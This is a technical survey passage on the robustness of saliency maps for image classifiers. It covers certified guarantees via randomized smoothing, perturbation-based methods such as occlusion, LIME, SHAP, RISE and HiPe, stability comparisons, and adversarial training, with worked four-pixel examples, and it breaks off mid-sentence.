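Apart from the rank correlation of integrated gradients, the gains are small. On networks trained to resist attacks, smoothing made little difference and sometimes made the maps less stable. One likely reason is that the noise was weak. Noise from a ball of radius 0.5 in 3,072 dimensions moves each value by only about 2 grey levels, far less than the 26 to 51 that Smilkov and colleagues recommend. These results therefore don't contradict the stronger protection that Dombrowski and colleagues found with heavier smoothing.

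### From noise to a guarantee

Experiments like these can't rule out a better attack, but a certificate can, because it is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size can change a result by more than a stated amount. Most certificates for saliency maps build on randomized smoothing, a technique developed for classifiers.

Suppose a network classifies many noisy copies of an image and calls 90% of them "dog". The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer, "dog". If an attacker shifts the image by $\delta$, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by $\delta$ as well. When $\delta$ is short compared with the noise, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the share of "dog" answers can't fall much. If the share was $p$, the new share is at least

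$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. With $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, a perturbation of length 0.25 can reduce the share to 61% at worst, and it takes a length of 0.32 to bring it down to 50%. Below that length, the smoothed classifier still returns "dog".

Cohen and colleagues gave the general formula for this certified radius in 2019:

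$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $p_A$ is a lower bound on the share of the most common class, and $p_B$ is an upper bound on the share of the runner-up. The proof treats the network as a black box, so it holds for any architecture. The shares come from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

### Certifying the top pixels

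Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, extended the technique from class labels to saliency maps. They treated each entry of a smoothed map like a probability, which requires the map of every noisy copy to lie between 0 and 1. Write $\bar{h}_{[i]}$ for the $i$-th largest entry of the smoothed map and $\rho$ for the longest perturbation allowed. If

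$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar{h}_{[i]}\big) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge \bar{h}_{[2K-i]}$$

then at least $i$ of the top $K$ entries stay in the top $K$. The factor of 2 allows for one entry falling as far as possible while another rises as far as possible.

The comparison with entry $2K - i$ comes from counting. Take $K = 10$ and $i = 8$, so the condition compares the 8th entry with the 12th. For fewer than 8 of the top 10 to stay, at least three newcomers must enter. At least one of them must have ranked 13th or lower and would have to overtake one of the original top 8, which the condition rules out.

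For the original four-pixel image with $\sigma = 0.1$, the condition guarantees that at least one of the top two pixels stays in the top two under any perturbation of length up to 0.005. No larger bound is possible, because changing every pixel by 0.0025, a perturbation of exactly that length, can make the two pairs equally bright. The guarantee does not cover the shift of 0.01 per pixel, which has length 0.02.

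The theorem gave useless bounds for SmoothGrad itself on ImageNet photographs, even after Levine and colleagues took absolute values and scaled each map to between 0 and 1. One reason is sampling error. With 50 copies and 150,528 values, a guarantee that holds with 95% confidence must allow an error of 0.395 in every entry, so two entries would have to differ by at least 0.79 to be ranked with that confidence. With 8,192 copies, the error falls to 0.031, but the bounds were still poor. For the version that averages squares, the best certificate covered 0.023% of the top entries, or about 7 out of 30,106.

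Their solution, Sparsified SmoothGrad, sets the largest entries of each noisy copy's map to 1 and all others to 0 before averaging. Each entry of the final map is then the share of copies in which that entry was among the largest. Capping only the largest 1% of derivatives gave almost equally good certificates, so a few extreme derivatives were apparently the main obstacle.

Levine and colleagues tested the method on 64 images with a 50-layer ResNet. They took the top 20% of values as the top $K$ and allowed perturbations of length 0.03. They report much larger certified overlaps than for SmoothGrad. Two unrelated maps would share 20% of their top $K$ by chance, so that is the baseline for judging any overlap.

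They also derived a guarantee for single values. Suppose the top 10% of values in each noisy copy are marked, and one value is marked in at least half of the copies. No more than 20% of values can be marked that often, because only 10% are marked in each copy. So with unlimited copies and a perturbation much smaller than the noise, the value is certain to stay in the top 20%. With 8,192 copies, $\rho = 0.03$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, the formula guarantees only that the value stays in the top 31%.

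A method that is easier to certify isn't necessarily more robust. When Levine and colleagues attacked maps of CIFAR-10 images, a slightly relaxed version of their method was clearly more robust than SmoothGrad, but only about as robust as the SmoothGrad variant that averages squared gradients. That variant's certificates on ImageNet were practically zero. Sparsifying the maps evidently makes their stability easier to prove, but these tests don't show that it makes them more stable than squaring does.

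### A bound on the angle that does not hold

Wang and Kong wanted to certify the angle between two smoothed maps. Their noise is uniform within a ball of radius $r$, and an attacker who shifts the image also shifts the ball. Only samples that lie in one ball but not the other can make the two averages differ. If $h$ is the smoothed map, $M$ bounds the length of any single map, $V_S$ is the volume of one ball and $V_U$ the volume that belongs to only one of the two, the map can move by at most $a = M V_U / V_S$. From this they derive a lower bound on the cosine:

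$$\cos\theta \ge \frac{\|h\|}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + a^2}}$$

They computed the guaranteed minimum cosine similarity for integrated gradients, using 100,000 samples per image. For perturbations of length 0.5, it was between 0.30 and 0.51 on an ordinary MNIST network, depending on the radius, and up to 0.64 on a network trained for stable maps. On ImageNet it was between 0.26 and 0.30. A cosine of 0.30 allows the map to turn by up to 73 degrees, so these guarantees are weak even if they hold.

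The bound is also wrong as stated. It assumes the worst change is at right angles to the map, but a change can also point in the opposite direction. Consider a network with a single pixel and the score $S = |x - 0.5|$, which two ReLUs can compute. Its gradient is 1 above 0.5 and −1 below. With $r = 0.25$, the smoothed gradient is 0.2 at $x = 0.55$ and −0.2 at $x = 0.45$, so the cosine between them is −1, although the formula gives a lower bound of 0.45.

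A correct bound would be $\sqrt{1 - a^2/\|h\|^2}$, which exists only if $a$ is smaller than $\|h\|$. This requires the original formula to give more than 0.71, but every value Wang and Kong report is below that. None of their 200,000 attacked MNIST images violated the published bound, which is some evidence that typical maps don't reverse in this way, but it doesn't make the bound a certificate.

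The ball is a poor choice for large images. Two balls of radius 3.5 whose centres are 0.5 apart share about 5% of their volume in the 784 dimensions of an MNIST digit, and almost none in the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet photograph. Without overlap, we can't use the argument to show that the two maps are related.

### Certifying individual pixels

We can't tell from a single overlap figure or angle which parts of the map are reliable. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) address this by treating the map as a segmentation, in which every pixel gets a label. They compute a map for each noisy copy of the image, label its top $K$% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant", and count the labels for each pixel. They certify a pixel's label if they can conclude with high statistical confidence that its true share is above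 75%, and abstain otherwise.

With their noise level of 0.15, a share of 75% gives a certified radius of

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.75) = 0.15 \times 0.674 \approx 0.10$$

Within this radius, the pixel's majority label can't change. Anani and colleagues state that the certified output also stays the same, but this is slightly too strong, because the majority label's share could fall from 76% to 51%, and the procedure would then abstain on the perturbed image.

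On the original four-pixel image, the shares are close to one half, so the procedure would abstain on all four pixels. Abstaining is more useful here than either of the two opposite gradient maps. The procedure would certify labels at this noise level only if one pair's sum exceeded the other's by about 0.20.

Anani and colleagues certified 12 methods on five ImageNet networks, using 100 images and 100 noisy copies of each. For maps computed at the input layer, RISE, which covers the image with random masks and averages the masks weighted by the scores they produce, had the largest share of certified pixels. LRP came second, while the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, gradient times input and integrated gradients had almost none. All the methods did better at the last spatial layer, where maps are coarser. Larger radii reduced the certified share for most methods.

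The share of certified pixels is only meaningful if $K$ is near 50%. With $K = 10$%, even a map of pure noise would place each pixel in the bottom 90% in about 90% of copies, so with enough copies the procedure would certify the whole map as unimportant. When $K$ is small, the share certified as important is more informative. The number of copies can also determine the result. When Anani and colleagues raised the threshold from 75% to 95%, the share of certified pixels dropped to zero for every method. With 100 copies this would happen for any map, because even if all of them agree, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the true rate of agreement exceeds 93%.

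They tested accuracy separately, using grids of four images from different classes. They measured how many of the pixels certified as important fell on the image of the chosen class. RISE and LRP were nearly perfect at $K = 10$%. At the last layer of the 18-layer ResNet, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the highest certified shares but located the right image no better than chance. Their maps there were almost constant grid patterns, which noise does not disturb.

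The success of LRP is harder to judge. Anani and colleagues used the $z^+$ rule in most of the convolutional layers and a signed rule in the fully connected ones. Sixt and colleagues found that the fine structure of maps made with this combination barely changed when they randomised the network. Part of LRP's stability may therefore come from ignoring the later layers. The grid results show that LRP responds to the class at the scale of whole images, but they do not show that the fine detail of its maps depends on the class.

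In a further test, they deleted the certified pixels in order of importance and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell. RISE and LRP again did best at the input layer. At the last layer, however, deleting the plain gradient's grid patterns also reduced confidence sharply, probably because a grid of blank pixels disrupts any image. On this evidence, RISE and LRP are the best choices for certified maps, although the small radius limits the certificates' value.

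### How small the certified changes are

The attack in the running example changes each of 150,528 values by up to 8 grey levels. When pixels run from 0 to 1, this change has a Euclidean length of up to 12.2, which is far longer than the certified lengths.

| Certificate | Length covered | Values that could each change by one grey level | Noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine and colleagues, top-K overlap | 0.03 | 58 | 8,192 |
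| Anani and colleagues, single pixels | 0.10 | 650 | 100 |

Neither certificate covers even an attack that changes 1,000 values by one grey level. More noise would extend both certificates, but covering the running example with a threshold of 75% would require noise with a standard deviation 18 times the distance from black to white, which would destroy the image. Certificates for a limit on the maximum change have the same problem because, as Wang and Kong note, their radius shrinks as the number of pixels grows.

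A wider certificate would also conflict with the requirement that a map should respond to a prediction attack. It covers every perturbation within the radius, including any that changes the predicted class, so the certified parts of the map can't change even when the prediction does.

Certifying a map also takes many more passes than computing an ordinary one. At the earlier estimate of at most 50 milliseconds per gradient, 8,192 copies take up to 7 minutes per image, and 100 copies take up to 5 seconds. RISE is much slower. Anani and colleagues used 6,000 masks for each map, so certifying one image from 100 copies takes 600,000 forward passes, or about 100 minutes at 10 milliseconds each. Processing many copies at once shortens these times, but certification still suits a few important images better than routine use.

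## Changing the input instead of taking gradients

The perturbation-based methods introduced in the first section change the image and measure how the score responds, whereas smoothed maps still come from gradients. Most of these methods change whole regions by large amounts, so their scores don't jump the way a derivative can. However, they need many more forward passes, and the user must choose what replaces the removed pixels.

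We can compare these methods on the four-pixel image (0.50, 0.51, 0.50, 0.50) by treating the left and right pairs of pixels as two regions and painting a region black to remove it. The table gives the network's score for each combination of regions, before and after the shift of 0.01 per pixel.

| Visible regions | Original image | Changed image |
|---|---|---|
| Both pairs | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Left pair only | 1.01 | 0.99 |
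| Right pair only | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Most of the methods below combine these numbers in different ways.

### Covering one region at a time

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their classifier found the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. This technique, known as occlusion, gives a patch $p$ the score

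$$\phi_p = S(x) - S(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

In one photograph, covering a dog's face with a square sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian". If the square hid the face but not a nearby ball, the most likely label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. Because occlusion measures the effect on the output, it can distinguish what activates a unit from what the classification relies on.

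In the four-pixel network, the left pair gets 0.01 and the right pair 0, so a reader could wrongly conclude that neither pair matters. Removing both pairs reduces the score to zero, but occlusion doesn't measure this because it removes only one region at a time.

### Removing many regions at once

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) removes regions in random combinations. For an image, it first groups neighbouring pixels into patches called superpixels. It then creates many copies of the image with different superpixels removed, runs the network on each, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the scores:

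$$\min_{g} \sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(S(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad g(z) = b_0 + \sum_i b_i z_i$$

The mask $z$ has a 1 for each visible region and a 0 for each removed one, and $x_z$ is the resulting image. The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for images closer to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises models that use many regions. The coefficient $b_i$ is the importance of region $i$.

The choice of weights can greatly change LIME's coefficients. If all four images in the table have equal weight and there is no penalty, the left and right pairs get coefficients of 0.51 and 0.50. With weights of 1 for the original, 0.5 for each image with one pair removed and 0.1 for the black image, the coefficients fall to 0.21 and 0.20. As the weight of the black image approaches zero, they approach 0.01 and 0, the values that occlusion gives. A LIME map is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its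 weights.

KernelSHAP chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values. For $d$ regions, of which $|z|$ are visible, the weight is

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)}$$

This weight is infinite when all or none of the regions are visible, so the fitted model must match the score exactly in those two cases. Sarpong and Commey explain that the coefficients equal the Shapley values if the regression covers every mask and has no penalty.

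With two regions, we can calculate these values by hand. The left pair adds 1.01 to the score if it enters first and 0.01 if it enters second, which averages 0.51. The right pair adds 1.00 or 0, which averages 0.50. After the shift, the values are 0.495 and 0.525. The ranking reverses, although neither value moves by more than 0.025. The number of masks doubles with each extra region and reaches about $10^{15}$ for 50 regions, so in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample of them.

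RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation) doesn't fit a model. It draws small random grids of zeros and ones, enlarges each into a smooth mask, and dims the image wherever the mask is low. It then averages the masks, weighting each by the network's score for the dimmed image:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} S(x_{z^{(n)}})\, \frac{z_i^{(n)}}{p}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a pixel stays visible. With many masks, $\phi_i$ approaches the average score of the images in which pixel $i$ is visible. If each pair is visible half the time, this average is 1.01 for the left pair and 1.005 for the right. After the shift, it is 1.005 for the left and 1.02 for the right. Every value includes the average score of all the masked images, so only the differences between regions are informative.

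### Searching for a mask

Other methods search for one mask that has a large effect. Let $m_i$ be the share of pixel $i$ that the method removes. A search for the smallest damaging mask can minimise

$$S(x \text{ with } m \text{ removed}) + \lambda \sum_i m_i + \mu\,\mathrm{TV}(m)$$

The second term keeps the mask small. The third, total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring mask values, so it favours connected areas. Without it, the search could select scattered pixels that lower the score the way an adversarial perturbation does. A later method, Extremal Perturbation, fixes the mask's area in advance, so the user doesn't have to choose $\lambda$.

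The result depends on whether the search is set up to lower the score or preserve it. If the mask can cover two of the four pixels, the most damaging choice is one pixel from each pair, $x_2$ and either $x_3$ or $x_4$, which lowers the score from 1.01 to 0.50. The two pixels that best preserve the score are the left pair, which keep it at 1.01. The search for the most damaging mask shows that the network uses both pairs, which occluding either pair alone does not show.

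*Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) criticises Extremal Perturbation for needing many settings and for producing two-valued maps, which hide differences within the selected area. The paper lists Extremal Perturbation among the methods that work with any model, but the method adjusts its mask by gradient descent, so it needs backward passes through the network.

Their own method, Hierarchical Perturbation (HiPe), tries to avoid testing regions that have no effect:

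1. Divide the image into a coarse grid and perturb overlapping squares, each two cells wide, one at a time. A 224 by 224 image starts with 49 squares of 56 by 56 pixels.
2. Wherever the confidence in the class falls, add the size of the fall to that part of the map.
3. Keep the squares that contain a value at or above the midpoint between the map's lowest and highest values.
4. Halve the cell size and repeat inside those squares.

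Cooper and colleagues report that the smallest regions are 4 by 4 pixels. HiPe has no random steps, so it gives the same map every time. However, they acknowledge that it misses features whose combined effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects, such as a microwave and an oven in the same picture. The two pairs in the four-pixel network are an extreme case. With black as the fill-in value, HiPe would refine only the left pair, because removing the right pair has no effect.

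### Why the scores change gradually

A ReLU network's score is continuous even where its gradient jumps. An occlusion score is the difference between two of these scores, so it is continuous too. If the network's score changes by at most $K$ per unit of Euclidean distance, a perturbation of length $\|\delta\|_2$ changes an occlusion score by at most $2K\|\delta\|_2$, because covering the same patch in two images never makes them more different. The same bound holds for Shapley values with a fixed fill-in value, since they are averages of these differences.

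For the four-pixel network, $K$ is $\sqrt{2}$ and the shift has length 0.02, so the limit is about 0.057. The largest actual changes are 0.03 for occlusion and 0.025 for the Shapley values, while the entries of the plain gradient change by 1.

In a real network, though, $K$ may be large, and an attacker could target the scores of the covered images without changing the original's score. Scaling the map for display can also magnify a small change, as an earlier section showed for removal effects.

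The argument also fails for methods that make an all-or-nothing choice. After the shift, the two-pixel mask that best preserves the score moves from the left pair to the right, as the plain gradient does. HiPe also switches the pair it refines. A LIME map can change abruptly if the superpixel boundaries change or if the penalty causes one region to replace another.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) list occlusion, LIME and RISE as continuous in this sense, and the plain gradient and optimised masks as continuous only under some conditions. This mostly agrees with the argument above. But they also list integrated gradients as continuous, which is false for the four-pixel network with a black baseline, because the map jumps from one pair to the other.

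### What replaces the removed pixels

A network can't process an image with missing pixels, so every method needs a value to replace them. For the four-pixel image, black gives the left and right pairs occlusion scores of 0.01 and 0. White gives both pairs −0.99, because painting either one white raises the score to 2.00. Replacing each pixel with the average of its region, as HiPe does, gives both pairs 0, because it doesn't change either pair's sum.

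Cooper and colleagues chose the local average because it worked slightly better in their tests, by about 1% in one benchmark. In photographs, averaging removes the texture and outline inside a region but keeps its overall colour. If a network recognises the sea by its blue, its output would barely change, and the map would wrongly show the sea as unimportant.

The altered images may also be unlike anything in the training data. If the score falls when a grey square covers part of a dog, the score alone doesn't show whether the cause is the missing part or the unfamiliar square. Sarpong and Commey describe two remedies. Prediction difference analysis averages over plausible values of the missing pixels given the rest of the image, and FIDO-CA, a mask search, fills the gap with a generative model. Both depend on a second model correctly predicting the missing content. If that model replaces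 the dog's covered nose with a realistic one, the classifier's score won't fall much, even if the classifier relies heavily on noses. Someone who controls the classifier can also build it to mislead perturbation-based methods.

Small regions reduce some of these problems but are less informative. Covering a single pixel rarely changes the score much if the network can use neighbouring pixels instead. Covering a large region has a clearer effect, but the map can't show which part of the region caused it.

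### Counting the passes

A patch of 16 by 16 pixels that moves 8 pixels at a time has 27 positions along each side of a 224 by 224 image, so it requires 729 forward passes, plus one for the untouched image. Covering each pixel separately requires 50,176 passes. At the earlier estimate of 10 milliseconds per pass, the patches take about 7 seconds and the single pixels take more than 8 minutes.

Cooper and colleagues report that RISE used 8,000 masks for a 50-layer ResNet. They explain that larger images need more masks, and that users can't know in advance how many are enough. The number of masks HiPe uses depends on the image, because it skips regions that have little effect.

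The table covers the methods in the sections so far. "Gradients" means the user must be able to run a backward pass, "layers" means the user must be able to read or change the network's inner layers, and "scores" means the user only needs to submit images. Times are in seconds per map on a 50-layer ResNet. The T4 times come from Muzellec and colleagues, who timed 100 maps at once. The RTX 2060 times come from Cooper and colleagues, who used 1,000 images from the MS-COCO dataset.

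| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Access | Resolution | T4 | RTX 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | gradients | pixel | 0.008 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | gradients | pixel | 0.007 | – |
| Plain gradient with FORGrad | 1 | 1 | gradients | pixel, fine detail removed | 0.009 | – |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 | layers | pixel | 0.08 | 0.10 |
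| LRP | 1 | 1 | layers | pixel | – | – |
| DeepLIFT | 2 | 1 | layers | pixel | – | – |
| β-smoothing | 1 | 1 | layers | pixel | – | – |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | part of 1 | layers | cell of the last grid | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 1 | 1 and part of another | layers | pixel | – | – |
| CAMERAS | several | several | layers | finer than Grad-CAM | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 20–300 | 20–300 | gradients | pixel | 0.43 | – |
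| SmoothGrad | 10–50 | 10–50 | gradients | pixel | 0.47 | – |
| Sparsified SmoothGrad, certified | 8,192 | 8,192 | gradients | pixel | – | – |
| Certified pixel labels | 100 times the chosen method | 100 times the chosen method | as for the chosen method | as for the chosen method | – | – |
| Occlusion, 16-pixel patch | 730 | 0 | scores | patch, in 8-pixel steps | 3.7 | – |
| LIME | 1 per sampled mask | 0 | scores | superpixel | – | – |
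| KernelSHAP | 1 per sampled mask | 0 | scores | chosen region | – | – |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0 | scores | smooth patch | 6.3 | 25.9 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 1 per step | 1 per step | gradients | smooth area | – | 53.4 |
| HiPe | depends on the image | 0 | scores | 4 by 4 pixels at best | – | 0.94 |

The two columns of times can't be compared because the hardware and software differ. The occlusion and RISE times also depend on each test's settings, which may not match the pass counts shown. RISE took about 800 times as long as the plain gradient on the T4 and about 430 times as long on the RTX 2060.

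Cooper and colleagues claim that HiPe is more than 20 times as fast as existing model-agnostic methods. In their own measurements, it was about 27 times as fast as RISE and 57 times as fast as Extremal Perturbation, but 16 times slower than the plain gradient.

HiPe's maps lost little in quality. In the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest point of a map falls on the right object, HiPe scored 54.6% on MS-COCO, against 55.6% for RISE and 55.7% for Extremal Perturbation. When Cooper and colleagues inserted pixels into a blurred image in order of importance, HiPe did best of the nine methods, but it did worse than RISE when they deleted pixels. Grad-CAM reached 57.3% in the pointing game in a thirtieth of HiPe's time, so HiPe is mainly useful when the network's layers are inaccessible or its last grid is too coarse. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that the pointing game gives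 higher scores to maps that match a person's idea of the object, which is the weakness the first section described for localisation tests.

### Are these methods more stable?

The continuity argument suggests that perturbation-based maps should be more stable than gradients. An early test found the opposite. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured stability by the largest change in a map relative to the change in the input:

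$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the map of $x$, and a larger $\hat{L}$ means a less stable method. They used $\epsilon = 0.1$ and searched for the worst nearby input with Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial using the results of earlier ones. They allowed 200 trials per input for most methods but 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to compute.

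On handwritten digits, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared LIME, SHAP and occlusion with the plain gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LRP. Small random noise hardly altered the predicted probability but changed all the maps, and in their example the LIME and occlusion maps changed most. LIME was also the most sensitive to the worst inputs that their search found. They concluded that perturbation-based methods are more prone to instability than gradient methods, but gradient methods could be unstable too. For one photograph of a bull mastiff, a barely visible perturbation rearranged the plain gradient map while changing the probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307.

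Their tests on tables of data compared only LIME and SHAP, because the other methods need gradients or activations. The examples in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* show that neither was always more stable:

| Dataset | Model | $\hat{L}$ for LIME | $\hat{L}$ for SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | random forest | 18.17 | 6.98 |
| COMPAS | logistic regression | 0.67 | 3.63 |

Each number describes a single pair of inputs. For COMPAS, whose features are categorical, the search covered only pairs of real examples. The Boston result is weak evidence about neural networks because it comes from a random forest. A random forest averages decision trees, so its output jumps whenever an input crosses one of their thresholds, and a removal score can jump as well.

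*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) made a similar comparison on logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough to provide a reference explanation. SHAP had the lowest average $\hat{L}$ of the three methods tested. LIME appeared to be the least robust overall, but its explanations were the closest to the reference. Here too, choosing by stability alone would have ruled out the most accurate method.

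Like the measure Pesce and colleagues used, $\hat{L}$ depends on the size of a method's scores, which can distort comparisons between families. On the four-pixel image, the shift of 0.01 per pixel gives a ratio of 100 for the plain gradient, 1.6 for occlusion of the pairs and 1.5 for their Shapley values. This gap comes partly from the jump in the gradient and partly from the small size of the removal effects.

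### Sampling noise and sensitivity to the input

The test by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also mixes changes caused by altering the input with changes caused by the explanation method's own sampling. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) calls LIME unstable by design because it draws a new set of nearby points at each call, and attributes part of SHAP's instability to sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) cites an observation that repeated LIME runs on unchanged images coloured the superpixels differently.

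This noise inflates $\hat{L}$. If two runs on the same image typically differ by 0.05, two images 0.01 apart will have a ratio of about 5 even if the method isn't sensitive to the input. A search for the largest ratio will also tend to pick cases where the noise happens to be large. The noise may explain some of LIME's poor result, but not the result for occlusion, which uses no random samples.

When RISE is run on the four-pixel image with 8,000 masks, the noise is larger than the difference being estimated. The left pair's true lead over the right is 0.005, but the estimated lead has a standard error of about 0.016, so 38% of runs would rank the right pair first. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of masks, so reducing it to a tenth would take 800,000 masks. Most of the noise comes from chance differences in how often each pair is visible. Dividing each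 pair's total by the number of masks that showed it, instead of the expected number, would remove nearly all of the error here.

Using more masks can't remove RISE's sensitivity to the input. After the shift, the right pair leads by 0.015, and RISE converges to this new ranking as the number of masks grows. A tester should use the same masks for both images, as with the noise in SmoothGrad. The lead changes by 0.02 in total. With 8,000 fresh masks for each image, the standard error of that change is 0.022, which is too large to detect it reliably, but with shared masks the standard error is about 0.0002. Running RISE twice on an unchanged image with different masks measures the sampling noise separately.

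Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, makes the same distinction by treating the number of samples needed and stability as separate parts of robustness. After comparing LIME, SmoothGrad and SHAP, he concludes that relying on current explanation methods may be worse than not using them. The noise in a sampled map is a weak reason for such a broad conclusion, because a user can measure it and reduce it by taking more samples.

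### A form of LIME that converges to SmoothGrad

The two families are closer than the comparisons suggest. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied a variant called C-LIME. It adds normally distributed noise to every feature instead of removing regions, gives all samples equal weight, and fits a weighted sum without a penalty. They proved that with unlimited samples it gives the same map as SmoothGrad with the same noise:

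$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S(a)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{cov}\big(a, S(a)\big), \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(x, \sigma^2 I)$$

The left side is SmoothGrad's average gradient, and the right side is the slope of the best linear fit, which can be computed from the network's scores alone. A user without access to gradients could therefore, in principle, recover the smoothed gradient map. For the four-pixel image with $\sigma = 0.1$, C-LIME converges to (0.52, 0.52, 0.48, 0.48).

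The obstacle is the number of samples, because each forward pass returns only one score, while a backward pass returns a derivative for every pixel. Agarwal and colleagues derived bounds in which the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features $d$ for SmoothGrad, but like $d \log d$ for C-LIME. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an unpenalised fit has 150,529 unknowns, so it needs at least that many forward passes, which is as many as finite differences need.

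The experiments used small networks with at most 15 input features. SmoothGrad and C-LIME agreed closely after about 100 samples. To test robustness, the experiments compared each input's map with the maps of 10 random neighbours and recorded the largest difference. SmoothGrad's maps changed less than C-LIME's at the same number of samples, and its change levelled off after about 200 samples. Because the two methods converge to the same map as the number of samples grows, this gap must come from sampling noise.

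Agarwal and colleagues also derived that if no gradient is longer than $G$, the map can change by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ per unit of distance. This limit is too low. For the one-pixel score $|x - 0.5|$, every gradient has length 1. With $\sigma = 0.1$, moving $x$ from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the smoothed gradient from 0 to 0.08, while the stated limit allows a change of only 0.05. Doubling the limit to $G/\sigma$ makes it valid and still supports their qualitative conclusion that more noise makes both methods less sensitive.

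In the experiments, maps became stable with fewer samples when the noise was weaker (smaller $\sigma$), even though weaker noise raises the upper limit on the maps' sensitivity. Weaker noise also reduces the sampling error, which probably mattered more with few samples and smooth networks.

### Recent comparisons on photographs

When Muzellec and colleagues tested FORGrad in 2024, they also scored perturbation-based methods on the stability and faithfulness measures described earlier. The stability score uses random noise, and these results are for the same 50-layer ResNet.

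| Method | Stability score (lower is better) | Faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Occlusion | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| RISE | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Occlusion and RISE were only slightly more stable than the plain gradient and clearly less stable than SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, so these results give little reason to choose a perturbation-based method for its stability. However, if RISE drew new masks for the noisy image, some of its score of 0.55 is due to sampling noise. The size of a map's values may also affect the score, since the version of SmoothGrad that averages squared derivatives scored 0.003, far below most other methods.

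RISE had the best faithfulness score of all the methods Muzellec and colleagues tested. They note that this may be because perturbation-based methods work the same way as the test, by hiding pixels and watching the output. That makes the score weaker general evidence, but it's still relevant to someone who wants to know what happens when part of the image is missing.

RISE did better in the 2025 certification tests by Anani and colleagues, covered in the previous section, probably in part because its smooth, coarse masks give neighbouring pixels similar scores. None of these comparisons used perturbations optimised to change RISE or occlusion maps, so they don't show how well either method would resist the map attacks described earlier.

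## Training the network so that its gradients are stable

Most of the remedies so far require extra computation for every map because they leave the trained network unchanged. The alternative is to train the network so that its plain gradient barely changes between similar images. The extra computation is then limited to training, and one backward pass gives a stable map.

### Training on attacked images

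Adversarial training replaces each training image with an attacked version of it. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* writes the goal as

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ for the training loss. An exact search for the worst $\delta$ is impractical, so training approximates it for every batch of images:

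1. Start with a small random change to each pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move each pixel a short step in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the total change to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for instance 40 times.
5. Update the parameters to lower the loss on the resulting images.

With 40 search steps, each update takes 41 forward and backward passes instead of one.

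The search for adversarial examples targets the prediction, so its effect on the saliency map is indirect. Suppose a linear classifier gives the correct class a lead of $w^\top x$ over its rival. An attacker who can change every pixel by $\epsilon$ can lower this lead by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. For the image (1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2), a classifier with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and one with four weights of 0.625 both give a lead of 1. An attack of 8 grey levels ($\epsilon = 8/255$) lowers the first classifier's lead by 0.03 and the second's by 0.08. Adversarial training therefore favours the first, which has the sparser map.

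Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same tendency in deep networks. Adversarially trained 18-layer ResNets had much sparser saliency maps than normally trained ones, and their maps mainly followed the contours of objects.

### Why the gradient comes to resemble the image

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) connected robustness to the alignment between an image and its gradient, in what *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* describes as MNIST-scale settings. For a linear classifier without an added constant, the connection is exact. The Euclidean distance from an image to the decision boundary is

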